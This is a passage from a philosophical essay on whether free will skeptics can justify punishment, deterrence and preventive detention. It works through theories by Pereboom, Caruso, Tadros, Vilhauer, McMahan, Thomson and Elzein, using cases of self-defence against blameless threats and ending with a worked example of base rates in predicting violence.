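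His theory would allow only sentences that are mild by American standards, since he thinks harsher ones add little deterrence. It is also hard to say how much any one offender has to repair, whereas a factory owner could measure how much smoke his factory emits.

These theories resemble desert theories because they burden people for what they did, but the two give different answers when a penalty would do no good. If punishing Cole deterred nobody, a retributivist would still think he deserved to suffer, whereas on Tadros's view there would be no protective duty to enforce. The theories are more alike in how they limit punishment. Tadros won't let the state take more from Cole than he owes, and he thinks Cole owes more because he acted voluntarily, so the duty limits punishment much as desert would. A skeptic about desert can accept that, but should explain why being reasons-responsive increases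 what a person owes if it can't make him deserve anything.

Alexander (2012), in *Can Self-Defense Justify Punishment?*, thinks Tadros's rejection of desert leads to gross mismatches between punishment and culpability. He also argues that Tadros can't account for punishing inchoate crimes, such as attempts. Suppose Cole had lunged at a man and missed, and the man never noticed and was in no further danger. Cole would be as culpable as if he had hit the man, but it isn't clear what he would owe him. Bronsther can handle this case better, because he treats both a stabbing and a failed attempt as evidence that the offender was making everyone less safe.

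Child (2023), in *The Unilateral Authority Theory of Punishment*, argues that Tadros shouldn't specify what wrongdoers must provide. Before the stabbing, Cole needed the other man's permission to do anything that would otherwise violate his rights, and they could have negotiated the terms. Cole ignored that authority, so Child thinks the victim, or the state as his representative, may now set the terms alone, within limits, and could choose punishment, compensation or nothing at all. This fits the common feeling that victims should have a say. But Child lets them impose burdens for many reasons, and a skeptic would have to rule out wanting Cole to suffer.

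### Free deterrence and a modest supplement

Caruso and Pereboom think the state can get some deterrence without any of these theories. If it detains Cole because he is dangerous, and doesn't hide this from the public, the news will deter some people from stabbing anyone. Pereboom calls this "free general deterrence", because self-defence already justifies the detention and the deterrence is a side effect of being open about it. Kant held that any action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it has to stay secret. Pereboom thinks that is too strict, because governments don't have to explain how their computer security works, but he thinks the state should be open about whom it detains and why. It could do this without naming anyone, which would add little or no harm.

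Free deterrence adds nothing to the severity of the sentence and doesn't rely on desert. Vilhauer (2024), in *Free Will Denial, Punishment, and Original Position Deliberation*, argues that it isn't free. A prison warden might want only to hold violent people in comfort, and think it wrong to use them to deter others. If he learns that conditions in his prison are deterring crime, and chooses not to make them more pleasant because he wants to keep that effect, he is using his prisoners after all.

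The warden isn't allowed to keep his prison unpleasant for the sake of deterrence, but Caruso's principle of least infringement already forbids that. Most people would hate to lose their liberty even in a comfortable prison, so some deterrence would remain, and it would still be free. Vilhauer's example therefore shows that free deterrence may be weaker than its defenders hope, and that they aren't allowed to strengthen it.

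Pereboom thinks that doing only what is needed to stop an offender from reoffending is too weak a deterrent to others for some crimes. People who manipulate financial markets, embezzle large sums or buy political influence are often rich and well educated, so reducing poverty won't stop them. They are also often good at weighing the likely gain against the chance of being caught. To stop such a person from offending again, the state might only have to take away her trading licence or her job, and Pereboom would bet that this isn't enough to deter others. He points out that the United States already imposes stronger deterrents than that and still has a lot of financial crime.

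Caruso disagrees and accepts only free deterrence. In *Rejecting Retributivism* (2023), a summary of his book of that name, he treats least infringement as an upper limit on every sanction. The evidence about financial crime doesn't clearly favour Pereboom. Weaker penalties might well make financial crime worse, but if strong penalties haven't stopped it, the problem may be that too few offenders are caught. Elzein cites research showing that the certainty of punishment is significantly linked to deterrence, while its severity is not.

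Pereboom (2019), in *Free Will Skepticism and Prevention of Crime*, says that he had only recently begun to pay special attention to how much deterrence is permissible. *Free Will Skepticism, General Deterrence, and the “Use” Objection*, a chapter in the same book, criticises his earlier view that general deterrence isn't a legitimate aim of punishment because it uses people. He now defends what he calls the General Deterrence Prerogative. It lets the state impose a harsher penalty than it needs to stop the offender himself, under these conditions:

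- Special deterrence already justifies some penalty for this offender.
- The new penalty is only somewhat more exacting than that one.
- It substantially increases general deterrence, substantially lowers the cost of deterrence, or does both.
- It doesn't hinder the offender's prospects of living at a reasonable level of flourishing.

Suppose an ankle monitor would stop a shoplifter from stealing again. The threat of a monitor would do little to deter other people, because shoplifters are rarely caught. Pereboom imagines that a substantial but manageable fine would deter many more people and cost the state much less. The monitor meets the first condition, and the fine meets the others as long as the shoplifter can afford it.

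That last condition may rule out fines large enough to deter. Suppose a man steals $40 worth of food and eats it, and the police catch one such thief in fifty. If he thinks only about money, it would take a fine of about $2,000 to deter him. Many shoplifters couldn't pay that without serious hardship, so the prerogative would forbid it. If the police caught one thief in ten, about $400 would be enough. This is another reason to try catching more offenders before raising penalties.

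Pereboom's other example is an insider trader who breaks the rules whenever she expects to profit. To protect the market from her, the state might have to ban her from the profession. A large fine might deter other traders and harm her less than losing her career would. In that case, she would be better off if the state used her as an example. The prerogative doesn't cover this case, because it concerns penalties harsher than special deterrence would justify. But the example shows that manipulative use isn't always worse for the person than incapacitation.

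Pereboom would also allow prison sentences of perhaps several months, partly because there is evidence that short sentences deter well when people expect to be caught. The state could also use these sentences when an offender refuses to pay a fine. He holds a strong but not absolute presumption against killing people, confining them for a long time or seriously harming them to deter others.

It is less clear what Pereboom can do about the poisoner. If the man poses no threat, special deterrence doesn't justify any penalty, so the first condition seems to rule out a harsher one. Yet Pereboom suggests elsewhere that fines and limited prison sentences could deter people from killing a spouse, even when the killer poses no other threat. To allow these penalties, he would have to change the first condition or find some small penalty, such as monitoring, that the man's record already justified.

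His main defence of the prerogative is that consequences should count for something. He points out that the police may arrest people on evidence that falls short of proof, though this means they sometimes arrest innocent people. That is a good example of a harm we accept for the sake of safety, but the police don't arrest innocent people to frighten anyone else.

Pereboom also argues that a small penalty doesn't treat the offender merely as a means. On his interpretation, we treat someone as an end if we allow him to develop his abilities and live a good life. Executing him prevents this, but a month in prison with classes and help afterwards needn't. Elzein convincingly objects that what matters is whether the person agreed. If I borrow money from you with a promise I don't intend to keep, I may use you merely as a means, even if you can easily spare the money and your life goes on as before.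 Vilhauer similarly complains that Pereboom turns a right against being used into a right against being used too severely. Pereboom could give up the claim about mere means and say that a mild penalty can still be worth the wrong it does, as Elzein thinks taxes can be worth their cost to taxpayers.

The prerogative also depends on the assumption that the extra penalty should fall on offenders. Suppose that making an infected child's quarantine slightly worse would frighten careless adults into taking precautions. Most people would object to doing this, even if it did the child no lasting harm. If Pereboom allows the state to treat the shoplifter this way but not the child, he needs a reason, and that reason could depend partly on a belief in desert.

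Pereboom does offer an argument that doesn't appeal to desert. Suppose Alice and Bob break down part of Zoë's fence and trample her plants. It seems fair to make them rebuild the fence, and unfair to make two innocent neighbours help. Similarly, someone who accidentally breaks their aunt's vase should replace it, even though they don't deserve to bear the cost. Pereboom thinks criminals likewise share a duty to compensate society, because they make an expensive criminal justice system necessary. This is a good argument for fines but a weaker one for prison, because being in prison doesn't repair any damage and costs everyone else more money.

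### What offenders would agree to

Vilhauer thinks the state can deter people without using anyone merely as a means, provided the people it punishes would rationally consent. Cole probably wouldn't consent if we asked him now, since he would rather go free. Vilhauer therefore adapts a thought experiment from Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would have in it. Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, in case it turned out to be theirs. He used the thought experiment to decide how to distribute things like income and opportunities. Vilhauer applies it to punishment, and asks people behind the veil to assume they will turn out to be convicted criminals.

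They would first want society to prevent as much crime as it could by other means, such as jobs, education and voluntary therapy. But they know that uncontrolled crime can get worse until society collapses into a state of nature, a war of all against all. They would therefore agree to punishment if it was necessary to prevent that collapse and better for them than the state of nature. Execution isn't better for them than the state of nature, so they would reject it. For non-violent crimes, they would choose fines in proportion to wealth. For violent crimes, they would accept prison, but only with humane conditions, regular visits, meaningful work and continual review of whether it was safe to release them.

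They would also let the state make prison just unpleasant enough that it didn't give people an incentive to commit crimes, if research showed that this made a difference. Prison would only have to be worse than life outside, which would be much better than it is now for people at risk of offending, so it wouldn't have to be very unpleasant. Vilhauer adds that imprisonment can be fully justified only in a society that also distributes wealth and opportunities fairly. No existing state does this, so none could fully justify imprisonment to Cole.

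This would clearly allow a fair society to imprison Cole while he was dangerous, and to fine the insider trader. It is less clear what the state could do if she refused to pay, because people behind the veil would be reluctant to accept prison for a non-violent crime. The poisoner might go home quite soon after his first review, unless releasing people like him would encourage enough murders to threaten society as a whole.

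Vilhauer thinks hypothetical consent can matter even if someone couldn't actually give it. Suppose a cult has brainwashed your friend so thoroughly that he can't agree to treatment. He would agree if he could think rationally, and this helps to justify treating him against his will. Vilhauer accepts that we should be more careful about applying this idea to punishment, because treating your friend benefits him, while punishing Cole harms him. This difference is important because, although Cole would benefit from living in a society that punishes violence, he would benefit even more if it punished everyone except him. So he has to accept his sentence because the rule is fair, even though the sentence is bad for him.

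Vilhauer openly includes one kind of desert in his theory, since he thinks everyone deserves certain rights just by being a person, whatever he has done. This kind of desert doesn't require free will. It limits what the state may do to Cole but gives the state no reason to make him suffer. Pereboom and Smilansky doubt that such desert can support much without free will. But Vilhauer could make the same argument by saying only that everyone has these rights, not that anyone deserves them.

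Vilhauer might still rely on desert when he explains why the state should punish only guilty people. He criticises another contract theorist for using a retributive idea here, and instead asks people behind the veil to imagine being accused of a crime. He argues that they would demand near-certain proof, as long as this still allowed enough convictions to prevent the state of nature. That protects innocent people very well in ordinary trials. But if framing a few of them were the only way to prevent the state of nature, it isn't obvious that people behind the veil would refuse, since they would all be worse off if society collapsed.

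The theory may also be unfair to victims. In earlier work, Vilhauer asked people behind the veil to assume that they had an equal chance of being an offender or a potential victim. They might accept harsher prisons and a lower standard of proof to prevent more crime. He now considers only the offender's interests because he thinks intentional harm needs an especially strong justification, and the state harms offenders intentionally but only fails to protect victims. He admits that he hasn't shown the result to be fair to the people punishment is supposed to protect. Suppose slightly harsher prisons would prevent forty stabbings a year in a country in no danger of collapse. People behind the veil would reject those prisons because they would expect to be held in them, and the interests of the people who would be stabbed wouldn't be considered.

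## Harming blameless people in defence

Suppose Cole attacks another stranger with a knife, and a passer-by can stop him only by breaking his arm. Almost everyone would allow it. Many would say Cole can't complain, because he is to blame for the attack. Free will skeptics can't say this, because they think nobody is ever blameworthy. On their view, Cole is as blameless as a man who attacks someone while sleepwalking. Pereboom justifies detention by the right to defend oneself and others, so skeptics need that right to hold against blameless people. Philosophers disagree about whether it does.

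The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes two ways to justify harming someone who hasn't consented. The first is that the harm is the lesser evil, as when a bystander turns a trolley away from five people and it kills one man. That man keeps his right not to be killed, so the good has to be much greater than the harm, and many people think he has a claim to compensation. The second is that the person is liable to the harm, which means he has no right against it, no claim to compensation and no permission to fight back.

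In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) distinguishes liability from desert. If a man deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even when nobody else is in danger, but there is no such reason if he is only liable to be killed.

So skeptics can say that Cole is liable without saying that he deserves anything. They have good reason to say this, because long detention is hard to defend as a lesser evil. Detaining Cole for ten years is a lot of harm to impose to remove a 30 percent chance of one stabbing. If he kept all his rights, the state would have to show that the danger was much worse than the detention.

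### The falling man and the drugged driver

Nozick imagined that you are trapped at the bottom of a well when someone falls in through no fault of his own. His body will crush you, but you will break his fall and he will survive. You could disintegrate him with a ray gun before he lands. Nozick suggested that the usual ban on harming innocent people may not apply here.

*Self-Defense* (Thomson, 1991) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing three cases. In the first, a man who hates you drives a truck at you across a meadow, and you can save yourself only by blowing it up with an antitank gun. In the second, the driver is not at fault, because a villain injected him with a drug that made him temporarily insane. In the third, a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff above your deck, and he will crush you unless you move your awning, which will send him onto the road. Thomson thinks you may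 save yourself in all three cases. The hateful driver may deserve punishment, but she argues that this can't be what permits you to kill him, because then you could kill him even when you didn't need to.

You also may not kill someone just because he will otherwise kill you. Once you aim the antitank gun, you will kill the hateful driver unless he shoots you first, but he still isn't allowed to shoot you. Thomson argues that neither driver has any right to kill you, so each will violate your right to life if he does, however good his excuse. Someone who is about to do that has no right that you not kill him. She thinks this is true of the fat man too, although he isn't doing anything. A bystander isn't about to violate your rights, so you may not knock him off a narrow bridge if he is in your way as you run from a gunman.

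Thomson's view is almost exactly what skeptics need, since it makes fault irrelevant. It also helps with the worry that nobody acts wrongly if determinism is true, because it implies that people can violate rights they were unable to respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives some support to this idea. If you promise to meet a friend for lunch and forget, you have failed in your duty, even if you couldn't help forgetting.

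Critics reply that a falling stone would then violate your rights as well. Thomson could say that only moral agents have duties, but McMahan argues that a man thrown off a cliff can no more follow a moral rule than a boulder can. Helen Frowe raises a different problem. Someone who maliciously blocks your only way out of a fire seems liable to be harmed. If fault doesn't matter, someone who blocks it by accident should be liable too, yet Thomson thinks you may not kill the man on the bridge.

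These objections weaken Thomson's view of the fat man more than her view of the drivers. Cole is more like a driver, since he moves his own arm and a moral rule could in principle influence him. The child infected before birth, whose case is supposed to show that quarantine doesn't require fault, is more like the fat man. Thomson also leaves open what you may do when an attack is only probable, as it usually is when a state considers detention.

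### Threats and bystanders

Otsuka (1994), in *Killing the innocent in self-defense*, denies that you may kill the falling man. McMahan (2018), in *Nonresponsible Killers*, defends the argument, which he and Otsuka developed independently:

1. It is normally wrong to kill an innocent bystander in the course of saving one other person.
2. There is no morally significant difference between a bystander and someone who threatens a life without being responsible for the threat.
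3. So it is normally wrong to kill such a person to save one life, whether your own or somebody else's.

McMahan applies this to a soldier in a just war who faces a boy of about 12. His commanders have abducted, brutalised, drugged and lied to the boy, and he will kill the soldier unless the soldier kills him. Most people would let the soldier shoot, but McMahan thinks shooting would normally be wrong.

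Someone who is sure that the soldier may shoot could reverse the argument and conclude that we may kill bystanders too. *Libertarianism without inequality (4)* (2003), a blog post on Otsuka's later book, quotes a passage in which he considers this reversal. Few people would accept that conclusion, so looking for a difference between threats and bystanders is more promising. Frowe says that killing a bystander to save yourself uses him, while killing the falling man only removes him. Caruso relies on this distinction between manipulative and eliminative use.

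McMahan answers with the case of a hiker standing on a wobbly bridge that you must cross to escape a murderer. Shaking the bridge until she falls seems wrong, even though you wouldn't be using her, since you would have been just as safe if she had vanished. Frowe agrees that you may not kill her, on the grounds that she is only an indirect threat. Caruso could likewise say that the danger comes from the murderer and not from the hiker. That distinction is natural, but McMahan will ask why it matters so much, since the falling man didn't choose to be above you any more than the hiker chose to be in your way.

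Skeptics can defend some kinds of restraint without winning this argument. As Elzein points out, people who wouldn't kill an innocent threat may still allow lesser harms when the danger is serious. Keeping an infected child in hospital for a month to save a hundred lives is clearly the lesser evil. But if Cole is morally like the falling man, it is much less clear that the state may detain him for decades to prevent one probable assault.

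### Responsibility without blame

McMahan thinks Cole isn't like the falling man, because a person becomes liable by being morally responsible for an unjust threat. His main example is a woman who looks after her car and always drives carefully. A freak event sends the car out of control towards a pedestrian, who has explosives and can survive only by blowing up the car. The driver has done nothing blameworthy, but she chose to drive knowing that this carried a tiny risk to other people, so McMahan thinks it is fairer for her to die than for the pedestrian to die.

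Suppose a villain has rigged a man's phone so that his next call will set off a bomb. The man has no reason to think that calling could hurt anyone, so McMahan says he isn't responsible for the threat and isn't liable. The same goes for the falling man, who makes no choice at all.

This doesn't seem to be the kind of responsibility that skeptics deny. Otsuka's later version requires only that the person is of sound mind, controls his actions and knows that what he is doing is dangerous. A skeptic can accept that Cole meets these conditions. Nobody needs to think the careful driver deserves to die, and McMahan's theory doesn't imply that her suffering would be good if the pedestrian were safe.

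Levy's argument from luck might still be a problem here. If Cole chose to attack because of a temper he didn't choose and a bad night's sleep, a skeptic who thinks such luck means he doesn't deserve to suffer may wonder why it is fair to make him suffer for that choice. The best reply is probably the idea behind Farrell's principle, that somebody is going to suffer anyway, so we need only a reason to prefer that it be one person and not the other. McMahan admits that the difference between the driver and the pedestrian is slight, but he thinks a slight difference can decide who should bear the harm when they can't share it.

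Critics think it is too slight to justify killing anyone. In a comment on McMahan's *Self-Defense Against Morally Innocent Threats*, Kimberly Ferzan asks how we can be permitted to kill a driver whom we couldn't even sue. She also asks why a man who has a sudden psychotic breakdown is less responsible than a woman whose well-kept car suddenly fails, since either could happen to anyone who goes out in public. McMahan concedes that the line is hard to draw precisely, but points out that courts already have to apply vague standards of fault and foreseeable risk.

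Cole is an easier case than the careful driver. He knows what his temper has led to twice before, so he is more like someone who drives a car after its brakes have failed twice. Unlike that driver, who could stop using the car, Cole can't simply get rid of his temper, but he could stay out of bars or leave his knife at home.

McMahan's theory helps skeptics less with people who aren't responsible at all. It implies that neither the infected child nor a psychotic man is liable, so the state would have to justify restraining them as the lesser evil. Pereboom and Caruso argue from the child to the offender as if the same right applied to both. If McMahan is right, the state may need a stronger reason to detain the child than to detain Cole, which reverses the usual order of the argument. Holding a psychotic man for many years would also be harder to justify than holding an equally dangerous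 sane one. Few legal systems work that way, though the result isn't absurd.

### Whose bad luck it is

Another way to justify defence against blameless people is to ask who should bear bad luck. Shlomit Wallerstein, also commenting on McMahan, says that the falling man has the bad luck to be a threat, and that he may not pass the consequences on to the person below. If he could steer away in mid-air, he would have to do so. You may therefore stop him from shifting his bad luck onto you, whereas killing a bystander would shift your bad luck onto the bystander.

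McMahan replies that Wallerstein is wrong about who is unlucky. If nobody does anything, the falling man lands safely on the person below, and that person is the unlucky one. This seems right about the story as Nozick and Thomson tell it. It is also true of Cole, who would walk home after the stabbing if everyone left him alone.

But McMahan agrees that the falling man would have to steer away if he could. Frances Kamm adds, as Thomson reports, that he would have to sacrifice more to avoid hitting you than a bystander would to save you, though she doubts that he would have to die. This may be the best answer for a skeptic. If an infected adult ought to stay at home for a month to avoid killing her neighbours, making her do so takes little that she was entitled to keep, even though she isn't to blame for the infection. The same reasoning supports restraining Cole, but only if the restraint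 burdens him no more than he would have to accept to avoid stabbing someone. He would have to accept a large burden, though perhaps not an unlimited one.

Some philosophers instead say that you may give your own life extra weight. This would let you shoot the falling man without claiming that he is liable, but it would also let him shoot you. It would be little use to a judge, whom Cole isn't threatening. Thomson rejects the idea partly because she thinks that whatever you may do to save yourself, you may also do to save someone you love. One could extend the extra weight to people with whom the defender has a special relationship, and say that a state has one with its citizens, but Cole is a citizen too.

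### Proportionality and necessity

A person who is liable to some harm may not be liable to greater harm. If a woman is about to slap you for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, you may not stop her with a flamethrower, even if you have no other way to avoid the slap. This is the proportionality requirement. McMahan divides it into narrow and wide proportionality, using the case of a man who shot four others on the New York subway in 1984 after they crowded round him and demanded money. McMahan thinks the shooting failed narrow proportionality because it was an excessive response to the four men, and wide proportionality because it put the other passengers at too much risk.

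McMahan thinks narrow proportionality depends partly on blame. Suppose a man is about to break your arm, and you can avoid all injury by breaking both of his. If he is fully to blame, you may do it. If he is blameless, and you could stop him by breaking only one of his arms but would suffer a broken finger, perhaps you should accept the broken finger. Ford goes further and argues that a defender must share the harm or risk equally with a blameless attacker if this lets them both survive.

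These views are awkward for skeptics, because they imply that if nobody is to blame, potential victims should always share the burden. The public would have to accept some extra risk so that Cole's detention could be shorter or milder. Jonathan Quong would reject this, since he argues that if two muggers threaten the same violence and one has a partial excuse, you may do just as much to stop either. Thomson likewise thinks fault is irrelevant when your life is at stake, though she leaves open whether it matters when you would lose only a foot. A skeptic could side with Quong, but most skeptics also want people to stop treating offenders as less important than everyone else, so it would be odd for them to insist that offenders bear all the risk.

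The principle of least infringement rests on the necessity requirement, which says that you may not do more harm than you need to. A milder measure counts only if you can use it, so your force isn't unnecessary just because a karate expert could have knocked the attacker out harmlessly. The milder measure's chance of success matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares killing an attacker, which has a 90 percent chance of saving you, with breaking his arm. If breaking his arm has only a 10 percent chance of saving you, killing him still seems necessary, but if it has a 70 percent chance, killing him may not be. Similarly, if close supervision would protect the public from Cole almost as well as a cell, the small difference may not justify locking him up.

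### Does double effect separate detention from deterrence?

Aquinas allowed people to injure an attacker as long as they didn't intend the injury. Caruso appeals to the same doctrine when he says that detention, unlike punishment, harms offenders only as a side effect.

Elzein doubts that Aquinas's idea fits even ordinary self-defence. If you save yourself by shooting a man in the head, it is strange to say that you didn't intend to hurt him. The idea doesn't fit detention well either if, as Shaw argues, taking away Cole's liberty is itself an intended harm.

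Thomson thinks the whole doctrine is mistaken. Suppose a pilot asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital. It would be very odd to answer that this depends on whether he would be aiming at the factory or the children. A defender of the doctrine could say that the pilot's intention affects what he will do if the bombs miss the factory. But then his willingness to do it is what matters, and we can judge that directly.

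McMahan's theory separates the two practices more convincingly. It makes people liable only for threats they are responsible for, so it could allow the state to detain Cole for the danger he poses, but not to punish him for the danger strangers pose. Tadros challenges this limit with a case in which Evelyn and Fred have each hired a killer to murder Wayne. Both killers arrive at once, and Wayne can survive only by using Fred as a shield against Evelyn's killer and Evelyn as a shield against Fred's. Tadros thinks Wayne may do this, although each of them would be killed to stop a threat that the other created.

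McMahan finds the case powerful, but he worries that if we drop the limit, we will have no principled way to rule out escaping an unrelated danger by killing a man who tried to murder you ten years ago. Deterrent punishment looks more like this second case, since Cole's attack is over and he has nothing to do with the next one. Evelyn and Fred are also plainly culpable, so a skeptic can't rule out that our reaction to them depends on blame.

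Elzein's limited evidence suggests that dangerous people offend about as often in prison as outside. If so, locking Cole up would only change who gets hurt. A retributivist might care less about prisoners, but a skeptic has no reason to. Elzein notes that prisons in countries such as Norway have much less violence than British or American ones, so the problem may be an argument for better prisons. Until a state has them, though, it can't count everyone Cole would have stabbed outside as saved by detention.

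### The worker in the well

Elzein thinks deterrence could in principle be a form of collective self-defence, even if it uses people, but she objects that it usually isn't necessary. She returns to Nozick's well and supposes that a woman works at the bottom of it every day. The well lies below a dangerous mountain path, and high winds keep blowing innocent people in. The woman could put up a fence, warning signs or a safety net, or ask someone to close the path. Instead, she disintegrates dozens of people a day for years. Each time, she would otherwise die, but it is hard to accept that she needs to kill all these people.

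Self-defence doesn't require every possible precaution. Wearing a suit of armour would make us less likely to die from stabbing, but people who don't wear one still have the right to fight off a knife attack. Elzein also doesn't think that neglect ever cancels the right completely. She imagines that you live near a laboratory whose drugs make its research subjects uncontrollably violent. The subjects often escape and walk in through your front door, which you never bother to close. She thinks you may defend yourself against the hundredth attacker as well as the first, but that leaving the door open becomes a more serious wrong as the attacks continue.

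She proposes that harming someone is less of a last resort to the extent that:

- You could easily have prevented the danger in some relatively harmless way.
- You have a special responsibility to take measures that would have prevented it.
- Your failure to take them means that you often or repeatedly need to harm people.

Elzein thinks existing societies do badly on all three counts. Besides social programmes like those Caruso recommends, she mentions preschool education, counselling for young offenders, removing lead from the environment, better town planning and fairer policing. She cites evidence that each reduces crime, and says some may do so more cheaply than punishment.

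This neglect weakens the case for detention too, but Elzein thinks it weakens the case for deterrence more. Once Cole is dangerous, nobody can give him a better childhood, so he is like someone already falling towards the worker. But when a legislature plans how to deter future crime, nobody is falling yet. The legislature is like someone choosing between building a fence and buying a better ray gun, so it can't claim that deterrence is a last resort.

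The contrast between detention and deterrence is less sharp than this suggests. Many of the people who will be tempted to stab someone next month are already adults, and a new preschool won't change them, but a threat of punishment might. And a government that plans to build ten more prisons is like someone buying ray guns, even if it will use the prisons only for detention. Elzein partly accepts this, since she says the comparison with self-defence becomes strained for detention too once we think ahead. Her argument really distinguishes dealing with people who are already dangerous from planning for people who aren't yet, and both detention and deterrence can involve either.

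The argument may also be stronger for skeptics than for other people. Suppose you throw away your Taser and then have to shoot an attacker you could have stunned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonas Haeg thinks your earlier choice doesn't count against you if the attacker is culpable. If he isn't, it makes the shooting harder to justify, though not necessarily wrong. A retributivist could therefore say that Cole, being culpable, has no grounds to complain about schools the state never built. But if nobody is culpable, as skeptics believe, every offender can make that complaint.

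The argument's implications are less clear for a state that inherits its predecessors' neglect. Suppose the worker retires and a new one takes over when there is still no fence and someone is already falling. The new worker is now responsible for building the fence, but she hasn't had time to do it, and she hasn't repeatedly failed to. By Elzein's test, defensive harm would be much closer to a last resort for her than for the woman she replaced. Likewise, a newly elected government could use modest deterrent penalties while it set up the programmes that its predecessors neglected. It might need those penalties for a long time, because a child who starts preschool this year won't reach the age at which people commit most violent crime for more than a decade. Fairer policing or counselling for young offenders might work sooner, and the government couldn't use the slow programmes as an excuse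 for delaying the quick ones.

Cole might object that the state punishing him is the same one that neglected him, whichever party is in office. A state remains bound by earlier governments' debts and treaties, so it would be strange if each election let it disown its failures. But whether a penalty is necessary depends on the options the state has now, and its past failures don't add to them. The state may still have wronged Cole through those failures long before he stabbed anyone, and a change of government doesn't remove that complaint.

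## Who may be detained, and for how long

A government that inherits its predecessors' neglect still has to decide whom to lock up now and when to let them out. Retributivists can answer both questions, at least in outline. On their view, Cole deserves no punishment until he has stabbed someone, and the state must release him once he has served the punishment he deserves. If the state holds him only because he is dangerous, neither limit follows, because he was presumably dangerous the day before the first stabbing and may still be dangerous in forty years.

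Time in detention reduces what an offender still deserves, but it needn't reduce the danger he poses. If Cole deserves ten years, then after six he deserves only four more. But suppose a court asks each year whether another year of detention is proportionate to the harm he would otherwise do. If the answer is yes this year and Cole never changes, it will be yes every year, however long he has already been detained. For reasons like these, Corrado calls pre-emptive and indefinite detention "essential and ineliminable features" of the quarantine model. Caruso quotes this passage and tries to answer it.

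### People who have committed no crime

Pereboom and Caruso accept that the state may sometimes detain people who haven't broken any law. They imagine someone gives a man a drug against his will. For one week, it makes him virtually certain to murder at least one person. There is no antidote, and he is so strong that monitoring him wouldn't be enough. Almost everyone would lock him up for the week, including the retributivists Caruso has asked. Retributivists can't say he deserves it, so they too need a view about when danger alone justifies detention.

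Corrado would also detain the drugged man, but he doesn't think we can learn much about competent people from the case. The drug stops the man from responding to reasons, and the law already lets the state confine people whose mental illness makes them both dangerous and unable to obey the law. Lemos (2024), in *Free Will Skepticism, Quarantine, and Corrections*, quotes Corrado's worry that if the state may act in advance against this man, it may do so whenever it can reliably predict harm.

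Pereboom and Caruso consider a case in which reliable brain screening shows that a man is virtually certain to commit rape and murder in the near future, and neither drugs nor monitoring would stop him. They say that "perhaps" their account would support detaining people on such evidence, but add that in many societies the state might misuse this power so badly that it would be better not to grant it.

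Caruso has since put more weight on protecting competent people. He borrows Jean Floud and Warren Young's idea that anyone who hasn't committed a crime is entitled to a presumption of harmlessness. This protects people from preventive detention, as the presumption of innocence protects them from punishment. If Cole's neighbour has a violent temper but can respond to reasons, we may argue with him or warn him about the law. We can't know in advance which reasons will move him, so Caruso thinks we should leave him free to decide. Caruso says this counts "strongly, perhaps even conclusively" in favour of waiting until a competent person commits a crime.

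Waiting may be less dangerous than it sounds, because the behaviour that makes someone look dangerous is often already a crime. In Caruso's example, a would-be school shooter posts a video of his plans, and the state could treat the video as a crime and restrain him for that. This is sensible in many urgent cases, but it makes the presumption depend on what the legislature criminalises. If the legislature made it a crime for anyone with a record of bar fights to own a knife, the state could detain many people who had never planned to stab anyone and still say that it detained only offenders.

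The presumption would also mean less if it applied only to detention. *Criminal Quarantine and the Burden of Proof* (Corrado, 2019) points out that milder measures restrict people too. Corrado thinks it would be odd for skeptics to say they respect the autonomy of people who have committed no crime while making them wear ankle bracelets. Caruso could respond by extending the presumption to monitoring. That seems right, since a state that has to presume someone harmless has no more reason to track him than to track anyone else.

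### Is the presumption only about poor prediction?

Several of Caruso's reasons for the presumption depend on present conditions. Psychiatric methods flag too many harmless people, screening for violent tendencies may be invasive, and states would probably misuse the results. A quick, accurate brain scan would largely solve the first two problems, although a state could still misuse it. Caruso also appeals to liberty and respect for persons, which would matter just as much if scans improved. But a carrier of a deadly disease has a right to liberty too, and Caruso thinks self-defence can override it. He needs to explain why it is harder to override the liberty of a competent man who is just as dangerous.

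Corrado offers a better explanation when he discusses a curfew in an area with high unemployment. Some of the people it confines would have chosen not to commit a crime, despite the pressures on them. The curfew denies them the kind of choice that defines a person's character. It also lets the rest of the community avoid its share of the risk, although he thinks the community is as responsible for the confined people's situation as they are. As long as a curfew costs less than dealing with unemployment, the community has little incentive to deal with it.

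Corrado also draws on Hart, who argued that the usual limits on punishment can be justified without retribution. If the state detains only people who have broken published laws, Cole's neighbour can stay free by obeying them, but he has no such control if it detains people because of a brain scan. Corrado cites Schoeman's admission that people whom officials have judged dangerous can do little to change those officials' minds.

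This reason would still hold if the scan were perfect, and it doesn't depend on basic desert. Anyone who can respond to reasons benefits from being able to plan his life around known rules, whether or not luck explains his choices. A skeptic therefore has two reasons to treat Cole differently from his neighbour. The stabbings are evidence that Cole is dangerous, and he could have avoided giving that evidence by obeying the law.

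The presumption therefore seems partly a matter of principle, but it probably isn't absolute. If a scan were as certain as the drug, leaving the man free to choose would almost certainly lead to someone else's death. Most people would detain him, and a skeptic who relies on self-defence would find it hard to object. For less certain predictions, a lot depends on how often they are wrong.

### How often predictions are wrong

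Suppose a test correctly identifies 75 percent of the people who will commit a violent crime and 75 percent of the people who won't. A state gives it to 10,000 people, of whom 5 percent, or 500, will be violent. The test flags 375 of them. It also flags a quarter of the 9,500 harmless people, which is another 2,375. It flags 2,750 people in total and is right about fewer than one in seven of them. If 20 percent of the 10,000 will be violent, the same test does much better:

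| Share who will be violent | People flagged | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Violent people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2,750 | 375 | 2,375 | 125 |
| 20 percent | 3,500 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 500 |

When the base rate, the share of a group who will be violent, is low, even a test with a small error rate will wrongly flag many people, because most of the group is harmless. If the base rate is 5 percent and the test is right 95 percent of the time for both violent and harmless people, about half of the people it flags will be harmless. This is a practical reason to wait for a conviction before detaining someone. People who have already committed a violent crime are more likely than others to commit one, so a smaller share of the people flagged in that group would be flagged wrongly.

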